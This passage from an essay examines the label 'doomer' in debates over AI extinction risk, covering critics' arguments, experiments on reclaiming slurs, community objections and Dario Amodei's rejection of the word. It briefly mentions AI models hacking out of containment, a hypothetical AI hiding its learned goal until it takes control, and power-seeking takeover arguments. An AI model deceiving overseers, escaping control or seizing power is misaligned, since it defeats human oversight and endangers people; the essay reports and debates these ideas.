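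She also said "doomer" was an "extremely effective insult" in Washington. But in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

### Two sides of one coin

Sanders's campaign alarmed the ethics critics for a different reason. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast that ridicules AI hype, devoted an episode to what they called his "descent into doomerism". They think doomers help the industry rather than obstruct it.

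Bender and Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the central passage of this argument. According to Bender and Hanna, both groups believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well "if we play our cards right". The groups disagree only about how well things are going so far. Bender and Hanna reject the shared belief and consider the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. In their view, a chatbot is an elaborate autocomplete that strings words together without understanding them.

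The description fits some people very well, such as Dario Amodei, who thinks powerful AI is coming whether or not his company builds it and expects great benefits if people handle it properly. It fits Eliezer Yudkowsky less well. He expects AI to be autonomous and powerful, but he wants an international treaty to stop anyone from building it, which would make no sense if he thought such AI was inevitable.

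Both men believe AI is powerful, and sharing that belief with the industry isn't a mistake if it is true. A drug company and a doctor who thinks its drug is lethal both believe the drug is potent, but that doesn't settle whether patients should take it. So the coin argument depends on the separate claim that AI can't do what doomers fear, and that claim has become harder to defend. Bender and colleagues recommend an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". They may have a point about the phrase, which suggests that the models planned an escape, but the hacking did happen.

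### Did doomers start the race?

The philosopher Émile Torres has a complaint that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argues that no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI than the people who now say it could kill everyone. The evidence is quite detailed:

- Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. After the summit Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel for money, and Thiel put in $1.85 million.
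- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, calls AGI the biggest risk of the century. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.
- Elon Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in 2023. Four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

Sam Altman similarly wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

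Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. Torres's history is sound within its limits, but nobody can say when the race would have started without them. Large technology companies had commercial reasons to build better AI regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote. Torres also treats a varied group as one person. Tallinn and Musk funded AI companies, but Stuart Russell, whom Lovely also counts among the doomers, has spent years criticizing how those companies work.

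When Kevin Roose put this kind of charge to Amodei in 2023, Amodei answered in part that conscientious people shouldn't leave AI to everyone else. Torres thinks that reasoning started the AI race. Yudkowsky can't give that answer, but he doesn't need to, because he now wants the race to stop. Torres also writes of ending the race's "madness" and agrees that it poses many dangers, so by the accelerationists' definition Torres is a doomer too.

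### September 2026: hype, or a warning?

Coxon's resignation brought these arguments to a much larger audience. Four days after his post, *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described "AI doomerism" as a well-tried way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation. Anxious readers had written to ask Tenbarge why a company would want people to think its product might kill them. Matteo Wong had offered an answer in *The Atlantic* in 2023, calling doomerism a decoy.

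The British writer Richard Seymour gave a fuller answer in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a warning also advertises the product, as Weiss-Blatt had argued about Altman in 2023. Seymour accepted that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believed what they said, but he thought their belief served the companies, because the danger becomes the reason conscientious people must build AI before worse people do.

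Seymour also objected to the theory. In his view, engineers who say that a language model has a "goal" are only describing a regularity in its output, as one might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. He argued that doomers then treat this figure of speech as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a better objection than Andreessen's toaster comparison because it identifies a particular step that could be wrong. But doomers can make their argument without the word "goal", since a system that reliably acts as though it were pursuing something could harm people in its way whether or not it has an inner life.

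The next day *Jacobin* published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips conceded that earlier technology booms had come to nothing and that earlier predictions of doom, including Y2K, had failed, but wrote that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" isn't that wolves don't exist. In *The Nation*, Futrelle, who took the doomers' fears seriously, called people who dismissed the danger "AI risk deniers". In the climate debate, Mann had accused the doomers themselves of a new kind of denial.

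The financial evidence is mixed on whether the warnings work as a sales pitch. Jacobin states in the caption to its main picture that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business", but Natasha Lennard had noted in The Intercept two days earlier that AI stocks fell during the latest round of warnings. A few days of share prices prove little either way.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Altman, Amodei and Musk had all just called for a slowdown, and Lennard thought speculating about their motives could waste a lot of time. She argued that, whatever they believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were starting to oppose data centers and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms.

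Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

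Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did throughout the study. If attention to one risk drained attention from the other, worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Adelstein's impression of what the public fears was apparently right, and the finding is as awkward for Sacks as for Lennard. The voters who turned against data centers less than two months after Coxon's post don't seem to have been distracted either.

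The experiments can't settle everything the critics mean by distraction. Reading a few headlines differs from living through weeks of coverage, and someone who says two problems worry them equally may have time to call a senator about only one. Lennard was also writing about what executives would rather not discuss, and Bender and colleagues were worried about policymakers. Legislators have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited staff, so extinction could crowd out bias or pollution in hearings and news coverage even if the public's worries stayed the same. Testing this would require counting hearings, bills and articles on each subject before and after a wave of warnings like the one in September.

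In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes users who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. If warnings of superintelligence have that effect, they could cause present harm even without distracting anyone from it. Hoes and Gilardi don't rule this out, because they measured worry about AI, and someone can worry about it a great deal and still trust what it tells them.

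## Who adopted the name and what adoption changes

Some people accept the name that accelerationists and ethics critics use to disparage them. The most visible is probably Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Its stated mission is to raise "mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to encourage better debate.

### Liron Shapira's show

Shapira titled one episode "DOOMER vs. BUILDER". In March 2025 he rebroadcast an interview about his own views as *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. He asks his guests for their p(doom) after a jingle, and writes the phrase with a trademark sign.

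Shapira is serious about the belief, although he presents it jokingly. In June 2026 he defended the claim that AI will "likely doom us to extinction" at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. Attendees challenged him one at a time while the audience voted on when to bring in the next person. Shapira (2026) gives three reasons for the claim: godlike AI is coming soon, its makers will fail to align the first systems with human goals, and even aligned systems would lead to a lethal equilibrium.

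In February 2026 he put his p(doom) at about 50% and said it was "creeping up". By p(doom) he means the chance that, in a couple of decades, the universe will have less value ahead of it than behind it, which presumably includes some futures in which people survive. He isn't a fatalist, and says that people like him are screaming because "we still think that the off button exists".

Shapira knows that some people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, consider "doomer" an insult. He gave his reason for keeping it in *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode with Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications. He says that about three-quarters of people with no technical background nod along when he asks them whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody. He concludes that the public won't think a doomer is crazy, and that the label "will be workable".

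This is weak evidence about the word "doomer". A stranger may nod at a leading question out of politeness, and Shapira says that these people don't lose sleep over the danger. He is also describing their reaction to the idea, and someone could agree that AI might kill everybody and still picture a doomer as the sullen young man from the 4chan cartoon.

Shapira tends to embrace insults. On another podcast he said "fearmongering gets a bad rap". But he told Stewart that he is "deeply offended" when people call doomers religious. He seems happy with words that describe what he expects and how loudly he warns about it, but objects to a word that implies he reached his conclusion by faith.

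Stewart puts his own p(doom) at 75%, well above his host's, but he is "not a fan" of the label and tries not to spread it. He sympathizes with journalists who need a short name for the group, and thinks resisting this one is "kind of a hopeless battle". A high estimate evidently isn't enough to make someone adopt the name. Shapira's reasons have more to do with how he thinks the public will hear it.

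### An economist and a programmer

James Miller, the economist who told NPR about his brain condition, accepts the name in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, where he writes that he is "derisively (but accurately)" called an AI doomer. He means that building an AI much smarter than people, before anyone knows how to align it, would probably cause human extinction "or perhaps something worse". He doesn't give a number here either. His example of something worse is an AI that its makers reward whenever people smile, to teach it to make people happy. The AI learns to value the smiles themselves, hides this until it has taken control, and then wires everyone's face into a permanent smile.

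Miller accepts the label "doomer" because he thinks it's true, though he concedes that people use it to mock him. He isn't trying to turn the insult into a compliment. Kaste may have been following Miller's own usage when he called Miller a doomer on NPR.

Miller also uses AI enthusiastically. He gives it his medical history, asks it to compare treatments, and says it is "essentially running my life", even though he calls it "the very technology I believe will probably end up killing me". His example shows that a doomer need not be hostile to technology.

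Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, uses the word only in his title. Borretti is a programmer who had been optimistic about AI, and his blog post explains how he became "extremely concerned". The title is a little wry, but the post is serious. He gives no p(doom), and extinction isn't his main subject. He expects people to give up control, and he describes two ways it could happen:

- People, companies and governments that hand more power to AI may outcompete those that don't, which puts pressure on everyone to do the same.
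- AI systems may become so capable and likable that people hand over power willingly, thinking that the machines will do a better job. Borretti adds that they would be right.

Borretti finds the competitive version easy to believe. An accumulation of small things persuaded him of the voluntary version. For example, he judged a paper against using language models in mathematics to be machine-written "slop" itself, and he keeps meeting people who treat ChatGPT as an oracle. He is therefore a doomer about permanent disempowerment, which many people's p(doom) includes, but everything in his post could be true without anyone dying.

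Supporters of the cause also use the word for one another. In the notes to *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, *Doom Debates* described the journey of the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (a different Miller) "from early AI researcher to pickup artist advisor to AI doomer". The description is friendly, but it doesn't show that he uses the word himself.

### Do AI safety researchers use it?

Shapira, James Miller and Borretti write and talk about AI risk, but none of them is mainly an AI safety researcher. Their examples therefore don't contradict Spencer Kaplan, the anthropologist who studied the Bay Area's AI safety community and told TechTarget he had "never heard of anyone in AI safety" call themselves a doomer. TechTarget itself is less categorical in the article, saying that people often use "AI doomerism" dismissively and "sometimes as a self-descriptor".

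Kaplan's remark is good evidence that the habit was rare among the people he spent time with, but researchers elsewhere may have adopted the name. When members of LessWrong discussed the word, one doubted that anyone had been calling themselves a doomer. Another thought people sometimes did, either to save space on Twitter or as "a sort of reclamation", usually after somebody else had used the word demeaningly. On this account, a researcher might call herself a doomer when replying to an accelerationist but never use the word at work.

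A LessWrong member who disliked the label suggested a more mundane reason for its rarity, which is that people who spend their time among others with the same beliefs seldom need a word for those beliefs. That would fit Kaplan's experience. It would also help explain why Shapira uses the label, since his show is for people outside the community and he has to tell them quickly where he stands.

A listener can't infer from the word "doomer" alone that the speaker is an opponent, now that Shapira has put it in the title of an episode about himself. The speaker's side used to be easier to guess. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told TechTarget that the word was "basically a group signifier" that marked its users as accelerationists. Even then, some people at safety organizations in Berkeley used it without contempt.

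### How taking over an insult is supposed to work

In reappropriation, a group adopts a name that others use against it. The best-known example is "queer". In *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013), the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues proposed a theory of how reappropriation works and tested it in ten experiments.

They define power as control over valuable resources, and treat an insult as one of those resources. A person who applies the insult to himself takes some control of it from those who use it against him. Observers infer that he and his group have power. The word then seems less negative, because people find it harder to look down on a group that appears powerful. Members of a group that feels powerful are also more willing to apply the word to themselves, so self-labeling and power can reinforce each other.

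*How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment on how the process starts. Volunteers thought of a slur for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the other half a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled power were much more willing to call themselves by the slur. In a follow-up that compared memories of the group's power with memories of the person's own power, only memories of the group's power made a difference.

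Another experiment tested how observers respond. Participants read a newspaper article about a public meeting where either a Crimean man or his audience used a derogatory name for him. The researchers had invented the name, so participants couldn't already have had feelings about it. Those who read that he used it himself rated Crimeans as a more powerful group, according to Paolini (2019), *The Use of Homophobic Labels*, a master's thesis that describes the experiments in detail.

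In other experiments in the series, people recalled a time when they had called themselves by a slur or a time when someone else had called them by it. Participants felt more powerful in the memories of self-labeling and rated the slur less negatively. *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2023) describes two such experiments, with about 74 participants on average and medium-sized effects.

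Bianchi and colleagues repeated the method with 158 gay men and added a third possibility, in which another gay man had used the slur. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Who used the slur in the memory | How powerful the participant felt | How negative the slur seemed |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.19 | 4.33 |
| Another gay man | 4.24 | 3.93 |
| A heterosexual man | 2.92 | 6.25 |

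The slur seemed much milder coming from another gay man than from a heterosexual one. If "doomer" works the same way, it should hurt less in the notes to *Doom Debates* than in a post by David Sacks. But memories are an imperfect test because the setting also differs, and that could account for some of the difference. A man who calls himself a name is often joking with friends, while a man who hears it from a stranger may be in danger. The Crimean experiment is a better test in this respect because everything happens at the same meeting.

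### What it costs the person who does it

More recent research found that reclaiming a slur can hurt the person who does it. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) reports on seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang, who compared people who said "I am X" with people who said "I'm not X". Observers found the slur less negative after someone had claimed it, but they liked that person less and considered them less worthy of a job or a promotion.

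In one of the studies, participants believed they were chatting online with someone called Minji, who mentioned her blog, whose title either claimed or rejected a slur against Asians. Those who saw the title claiming the slur were significantly less willing to let Minji lead their next task. Across the studies, the backlash was concentrated among people who most strongly believed that existing social hierarchies are fair.

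This may help explain why commentators seem to have taken up "doomer" more readily than researchers. Shapira has his own show, and a provocative name probably brings him viewers. A researcher who wants a job at an AI company or a meeting with a senator has more to lose, especially if Jasmine Sun is right that the label has low status. But the studies concerned slurs against ethnic groups and women, and nobody has run these experiments with the word "doomer", so the effect could be smaller or absent.

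### Where the comparison with AI doomers holds

Galinsky and colleagues observed their effects only with derogatory words. They found no comparable effects when people applied a plain description such as "woman" or a majority label such as "straight" to themselves. "Doomer" is derogatory when Marc Andreessen uses it, so there is stigma to weaken. Some journalists use it as an ordinary name for one side of an argument, and there Shapira's adoption of it can't remove much stigma because the word carries less to begin with.

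The group also needs some power, or at least a sense of it. Activists founded Queer Nation in 1990, after gay people had gained some social acceptance, and made "queer" a public rallying cry. People who warn about extinction from AI have some power too, because famous scientists and rich donors support them.

The theory predicts that a group will look more powerful when its members adopt an insult, and that the insult will then lose force. But critics such as Sacks object to doomers partly because they think doomers have too much power, and they might take doomers' confidence in using the name as proof.

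Reclaiming a word also seems to fail when people think the contempt behind it is justified. *Reclamation*, a philosophical study by Popa-Wyatt, gives "Nazi" as an example. Nobody thinks better of Nazis because they use the name proudly. Many critics think AI doomers' mistaken views do harm, by holding back medicine or by advertising AI companies' products. Using the name proudly doesn't answer that charge, so it gives these critics no reason to change their minds.

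Popa-Wyatt distinguishes three levels of reclaiming. Individuals use the word for themselves or each other, then the group adopts it as a symbol to rally around, and finally outsiders accept the new meaning. Shapira's use of "doomer" is at the first level. The second still seems distant, since a member of MIRI's communications team tries not to spread the term and many of Garrison Lovely's interviewees would rather be called advocates for AI safety.

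"Deplorables" may be a closer precedent than "queer". Hillary Clinton used the word in 2016 for half of Donald Trump's supporters, and some of them then adopted it. Popa-Wyatt mentions it as a case where a group reclaimed a word because it felt insulted, whether or not the group was oppressed. Like AI doomers, Trump's supporters are united by what they think, and any of them can leave the group.

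The largest difference between AI doomers and most of the groups in the experiments is that a doomer, in Miller's sense, has made a prediction. Evidence could show that he should drop both the prediction and the name, whereas no new evidence about the world could make it a mistake for a gay man to call himself queer. Taking the shame out of "doomer" makes the prediction easier to say aloud, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be right.

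People do revise these beliefs. Borretti used to be an optimist, and Liam Robins, a guest on *Doom Debates*, raised his p(doom) from 3% to 8% while talking to Shapira. Robins could do this without changing what he called himself, but if a guest persuaded Shapira that the risk was 1%, Shapira would have to give up a description of himself that he has used in front of his whole audience. Some people in AI safety object to any such label, even a friendly one, partly because it can turn a belief into an identity. People who use such a label can still change their minds, as did a peak-oil writer who was still signing himself Doctor Doom when he published "Confessions of an Ex-Doomer" in 2006.

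## Who rejected the name and why

The fullest case against the word "doomer" is an essay that a LessWrong member posted in mid-2023. The writer addressed it mainly to friends and colleagues who had picked up "doomer" as the usual word and meant no harm by it, not to accelerationists. Some readers wrote back to defend the word.

### From a belief to an identity

The writer worried mainly that the label changes how people hold a belief. Someone who thinks, on the evidence so far, that AI will probably kill everyone can change their mind next month, but being a doomer is more like belonging to a political party. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so a name for one group soon leads to names for the others, and the writer had already heard of "not-Doomers" and "Foomers". (The second presumably comes from "foom", slang for an AI making itself much smarter very quickly.) People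 then start defending their side instead of weighing the arguments.

A version of the essay on the EA Forum opens with an argument from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that is part of their identity. He thought this was why discussions of religion and politics are so useless, and why even comparing Ford and Chevy pickup trucks can be risky in some company. He advised letting as few things as possible into your identity.

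One reader thought the essay was wrong to blame the word. Twitter users share posts with their own followers, so this reader expected them to split into tribes whatever words they used, and thought giving up "doomer" would make a negligible difference. The word's history slightly weakens this argument, because members of a peak-oil message board were already sorting each other into optimists, moderates and doomers in February 2005, before Twitter existed.

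Another reader pointed out that almost every label for a group of people is too crude for clear thinking. The writer answered that people chose the names "rationalist" and "effective altruist" for themselves, and that both describe a broad outlook. "Doomer", in contrast, describes a narrower belief about what will happen, and new evidence about it keeps arriving. One commenter used "doomer" more broadly, for a cluster of beliefs common at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, of which pessimism about AI was only one.

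In a separate LessWrong argument about people who had begun calling themselves "AI optimists", one member objected that nobody in the community saw themselves as part of a pessimist camp, so it was false to describe them that way. Another member replied that they were in fact pessimistic, and that a description can be true of people even if they sensibly decline to make it part of their identity.

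Graham's advice is about how people should think of themselves, so it doesn't help a reporter decide what to call someone who expects AI to kill everyone. The identity argument also assumes that people called doomers become less willing to change their estimates of the risk than people with the same estimates and no label, and nobody seems to have tested this.

### A name that outsiders chose

The writer also objected that outsiders had applied the word, often to mock. In most other settings, calling people by a name they hadn't chosen and mostly hadn't adopted would seem hostile, and people who feel ridiculed are unlikely to have a useful discussion. The writer reproduced some unfriendly Twitter posts and noted how much "doomer" now sounds like "boomer", which people had been using for years to dismiss the opinions of the old.

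A commenter replied that "doomer" was common at Constellation, a Berkeley research center for AI safety, and at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and that people there often used it to name a real cluster of views rather than as a slur. Nirit Weiss-Blatt later identified Open Philanthropy, where some of these people worked, as the largest funder of the groups David Sacks called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

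These were the people the writer most wanted to persuade. Someone in a Berkeley office may say "doomer" without contempt, but a colleague who last saw the word in an accelerationist's post may well hear contempt in it. Friendly use also makes the word seem like the standard term, and the writer thought this was how it had spread to people who were themselves pessimistic about AI.

One reader objected much more strongly, arguing that the whole purpose of such a label is to oversimplify an argument so that people can ignore it. This reader would treat anyone who says "doomer" as unserious. The writer agreed about some people who use the word, but not about those who only wanted a short description.

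Another reader expected critics to shrug and say, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When asked whether anyone had said that, the reader remembered a Twitter meme but couldn't find it. Futrelle's 2026 article in *The Nation* is now an example, with "AI Risk Deniers" in its title.

### A poll at a party

When the writer began the essay, they took "doomer" to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%. They then asked a few people at a party what it meant and got answers they described as moderately different.

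A few guests at one party are too small a sample to show how the public understands the word. But they probably knew more about the subject than most people do, so if they disagreed about what a doomer is, newspaper readers are likely to disagree more.

The writer suggested saying what one means, as in "people who assign 80+% to Doom". The writer thought the extra length might be an advantage, because if it takes more effort to talk about a group, speakers may spend more of their time on the arguments and evidence.

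### The search for another name

The most forceful reply came from a commenter who was willing to give up the word but wanted a replacement first. People were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on "a very significant political program", the commenter wrote, and others were going to discuss it and needed something to call it. The movement's members used to call themselves the AI safety or AI alignment community. Yudkowsky had recently campaigned to replace those terms with "AI notkilleveryoneism", but hardly anyone had followed him. The commenter chose to say "doomers" and be called rude rather than say "AI safety" and be told that it now meant a different group.

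Yudkowsky wanted a new name because he thought other people had taken over "AI safety". According to another commenter, he said the term had come to mean research topics that were easy to publish and fund, many of them associated with the academic left. Someone else replied that people usually call that AI ethics. Yudkowsky seems to have lost this argument, because "AI safety" is still in general use, including among many of the people *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls doomers.

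"AI notkilleveryoneism" is awkward to say and may also be inaccurate. One LessWrong member compared it to "Putin not-kill-everybodyism", imagining someone who claims to work on that but admits, when pressed, that Vladimir Putin probably wouldn't kill literally everyone. This person mostly wants to keep Putin from gaining power, because they fear a war that kills more than 10 million people and bad leaders who stay in charge for a long time. The worry is serious, but the name would mislead listeners about what the person expects. Many people who work on AI risk similarly fear a permanent loss of control that some or all of humanity might survive.

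The essay suggested "AI pessimist" for people who think bad outcomes quite likely. A commenter objected that this would also describe Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics. Both are very pessimistic about AI but "savagely critical" of the idea that it will cause doom. The term would therefore cover both Yudkowsky and some of his fiercest critics.

"Pessimist" can also mislabel people who think the problem can be addressed. In a Facebook argument with Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun urged scientists to speak up if they didn't believe in extinction scenarios or thought people had the agency to make AI safe. Bengio answered that people do have agency, but that they were spending 50 to 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on safety and governance. News articles called LeCun the optimist and Bengio the pessimist, although Bengio was asking for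 more investment in a problem he thought people could do something about. Another LessWrong member, who favored a treaty against superintelligence, remarked that he could call himself an "AI optimist" because he thought such a treaty was quite achievable. Some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity could also call themselves AI optimists, since they would welcome that outcome.

Other proposals had difficulties of their own:

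| Proposed name | Whom it was meant for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI concerned | People who think outcomes could be bad enough to worry about | Also describes people worried only about fraud or unemployment |
| MIRI-style pessimist | People who share the whole cluster of beliefs common at MIRI | Means nothing to anyone who hasn't heard of MIRI |
| AI strategist | Bengio, Yudkowsky and others who want to reduce the risk | Could equally be a job title at a bank |
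| AI prepper | A general replacement for "doomer" | Suggests stockpiled food, as "doomer" did in the Y2K years |
| Risk mitigator | A general replacement for "doomer" | Doesn't say which risk |

The post that recommended "AI strategist" also compared people on the other side to extremists, and one member complained that the writer was manipulating definitions in his own favor. People seldom propose equally neutral names for themselves and their opponents, though another member thought "AI risk skeptics" was a fair name for people who doubt the danger.

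Nobody has shown why all these names failed, but some reasons are fairly obvious. People who say "doomer" as an insult don't want a politer word, and people who spend their time among fellow believers rarely need one. The remaining people are journalists, neutral observers and polite critics, who would have to agree on a replacement because nobody can choose one for them. The commenter who chose to be rude thought the choice was up to the doomers. Another thought the only hope was for someone to invent a catchy name and see whether it spread. Even a name that caught on might not last, because a respectable name attracts newcomers who want to use it for something else. Yudkowsky thought this had happened to "AI safety".

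### Why the word makes Amodei angry

The most prominent person to reject the name is probably Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2025 he told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the *Big Technology Podcast*, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

Amodei said that accelerationists who call him a doomer "completely lack any moral credibility", and he explained his anger by talking about his father, who died of a rare illness in 2006. Three or four years later, the cure rate had risen from 50% to roughly 95%. According to Kantrowitz's profile of Amodei for Big Technology (2025), the death led him to switch from theoretical physics to biology. He later moved into AI because the problems of biology seemed too complex for human researchers to solve alone. Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, but Amodei already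 accepts that people die when a cure comes late.

He was denying a claim about policy. He imagined a critic saying "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down", and replied that he warned about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down. But he said that if models became several years more advanced while the methods for controlling them stayed as they were in 2025, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown, so the imagined critic would now be right that he wants one. That doesn't make his earlier anger insincere, because he had said in advance what would change his mind.

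Kantrowitz reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw Amodei as a "control-oriented 'doomer'" who wanted to slow AI progress, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said that Amodei considered AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he wanted rivals to copy his company's safety practices.

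Lichtenberg (2025) covered the interview for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. The article reports Amodei's anger at the label, but it opens with "The doomers versus the optimists" and soon adds "The Nvidia camp and the Anthropic camp". Many readers will have put Amodei among the doomers before reaching his objection.

### The people Amodei calls doomers

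Amodei rejects the label for himself but applies it to others. Near the end of the same interview he said, "I'm not, but there are doomers out there". He meant people who say they know that nobody can build advanced AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". He agreed that AI could be dangerous to humanity as a whole, but rejected the idea that anyone could logically prove there was no way to make it safe. He also criticized investors who wanted no regulation for ten years, and called both positions "intellectually and morally unserious".

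Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned readers against "doomerism", by which he meant both fatalism and quasi-religious thinking, though he had used the politer term "AI safety advocates" a few lines earlier. In a footnote, he criticized prophecies of salvation through AI for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

Amodei also describes an argument that he thinks many doomers rely on. Companies train AI systems to pursue many goals, such as designing a drug or writing an app. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so a system may learn to seek power in general, and a capable enough system would eventually take it from humans. Amodei replies that people who rely on this mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for definitive proof. He says it assumes that an AI consistently pursues a single, narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models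 pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

Amodei then accepts a milder version of the argument. He says AI systems behave in strange ways that nobody intended, and that some of this behavior will be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might absorb the idea of rebelling from science fiction, or decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals. He considers misalignment a real risk, but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He and the people he calls doomers fear many of the same outcomes, and disagree mostly about how confident anyone can be that they will happen.

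If a doomer has to believe that doom is inevitable, the name doesn't fit Yudkowsky, the usual example. He wants people to stop building AI until they are ready, which implies that they could be ready one day. Shapira and Harlan Stewart of MIRI discussed Amodei's essay on *Doom Debates*, and the title of one segment, "The 'Inevitability' Strawman", suggests they made the same complaint. Amodei's broader phrase, "or even probable", does apply to Yudkowsky, but it describes a high estimate of the risk rather than a religious belief.

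Yudkowsky is asking for an agreement to stop building AI, and Amodei was more fatalistic than he was about getting one. Amodei wrote that AI is so valuable, and an agreement so hard to enforce, that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade rival powers to stop.

Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of trying to look like the sensible man in the middle by striking down "anyone who speaks too plainly". He called this "asymmetric bothsidesism", because he thinks the evidence is much stronger on one side. Amodei, however, had a practical reason for his criticism. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that the resulting backlash left the issue polarized and politically stuck.

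He offers this as his impression, and it may be partly right. But his essay also gives another explanation, that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, so even the simplest restrictions struggle to pass. Companies with that much at stake would probably have fought regulation no matter how politely anyone asked for it.

### Fatalism, exaggeration and politics

People who reject the name usually object that it implies fatalism, that it overstates how likely they think catastrophe is, or that their opponents use it to attack them politically.

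Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, said he is "not a hardcore AI doomer" because he doesn't see catastrophe as "anything close to inevitable" (The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*). He usually reminds his listeners how much about AI is unknown, but here he was speaking on a show whose audience was already worried. The word "hardcore" leaves open whether he is a milder kind of doomer. By his standard, very few people in the AI debate would be hardcore doomers, since most of those who expect the worst are still trying to prevent it.

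Objections that the label exaggerates are harder to settle, because they depend on how high someone's estimate of the risk must be before the speaker calls them a doomer. The web address of a March 2023 post by Astral Codex Ten (2023) reads "why I am not as much of a doomer", which implies that people can be doomers to different degrees. The post says that the average online debate is between someone who thinks the risk is zero and someone who thinks it is any other number, and agrees that these are the most important debates for now. If "doomer" covers every number except zero, it will overstate the views of nearly everyone it describes.

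The same post, in which the author explains why he was less of a doomer, recommends a related argument by Katja Grace. A year later, *The New Yorker* made her the central figure of "O.K., Doomer" and its main example of a doomer.

Exaggeration can't be everyone's reason, since Stewart's p(doom) is high enough for most definitions and he dislikes the word anyway.

Amodei was angry largely for political reasons, describing the word as an insult from people who wanted to discredit his support for regulation and limits on chip exports. Others have the same complaint about Sacks and his "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and started an AI super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that being called a doomer in Silicon Valley hurts a person's status.

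An opponent could answer that a label can be both politically useful and accurate. Calling a politician a protectionist may lose him votes, but it is fair if he wants higher tariffs. "Doomer" is easier to abuse because it has so many meanings. Sacks can use it to attack people for wanting regulation while making them sound as if they have given up on the human race. Amodei is in a weak position to complain about this because he uses "doomer" against people who are more worried than he is, and several of them could object to his description of their views just as he objects to Huang's description of his.

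## Whether the risk estimates of people called doomers fit the word

Many people called doomers complain that the word exaggerates their views, because they think humanity will probably survive. Many of them have stated a p(doom), so readers can check this complaint.

The first six people in the table call themselves doomers or are described as doomers by other writers, though Evan Hubinger's case is marginal. He publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning, and Lichtenberg's article about Coxon has "AI doomer moment" in its headline. The last two rows give sceptical views for comparison. Axios collected the statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the figure for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

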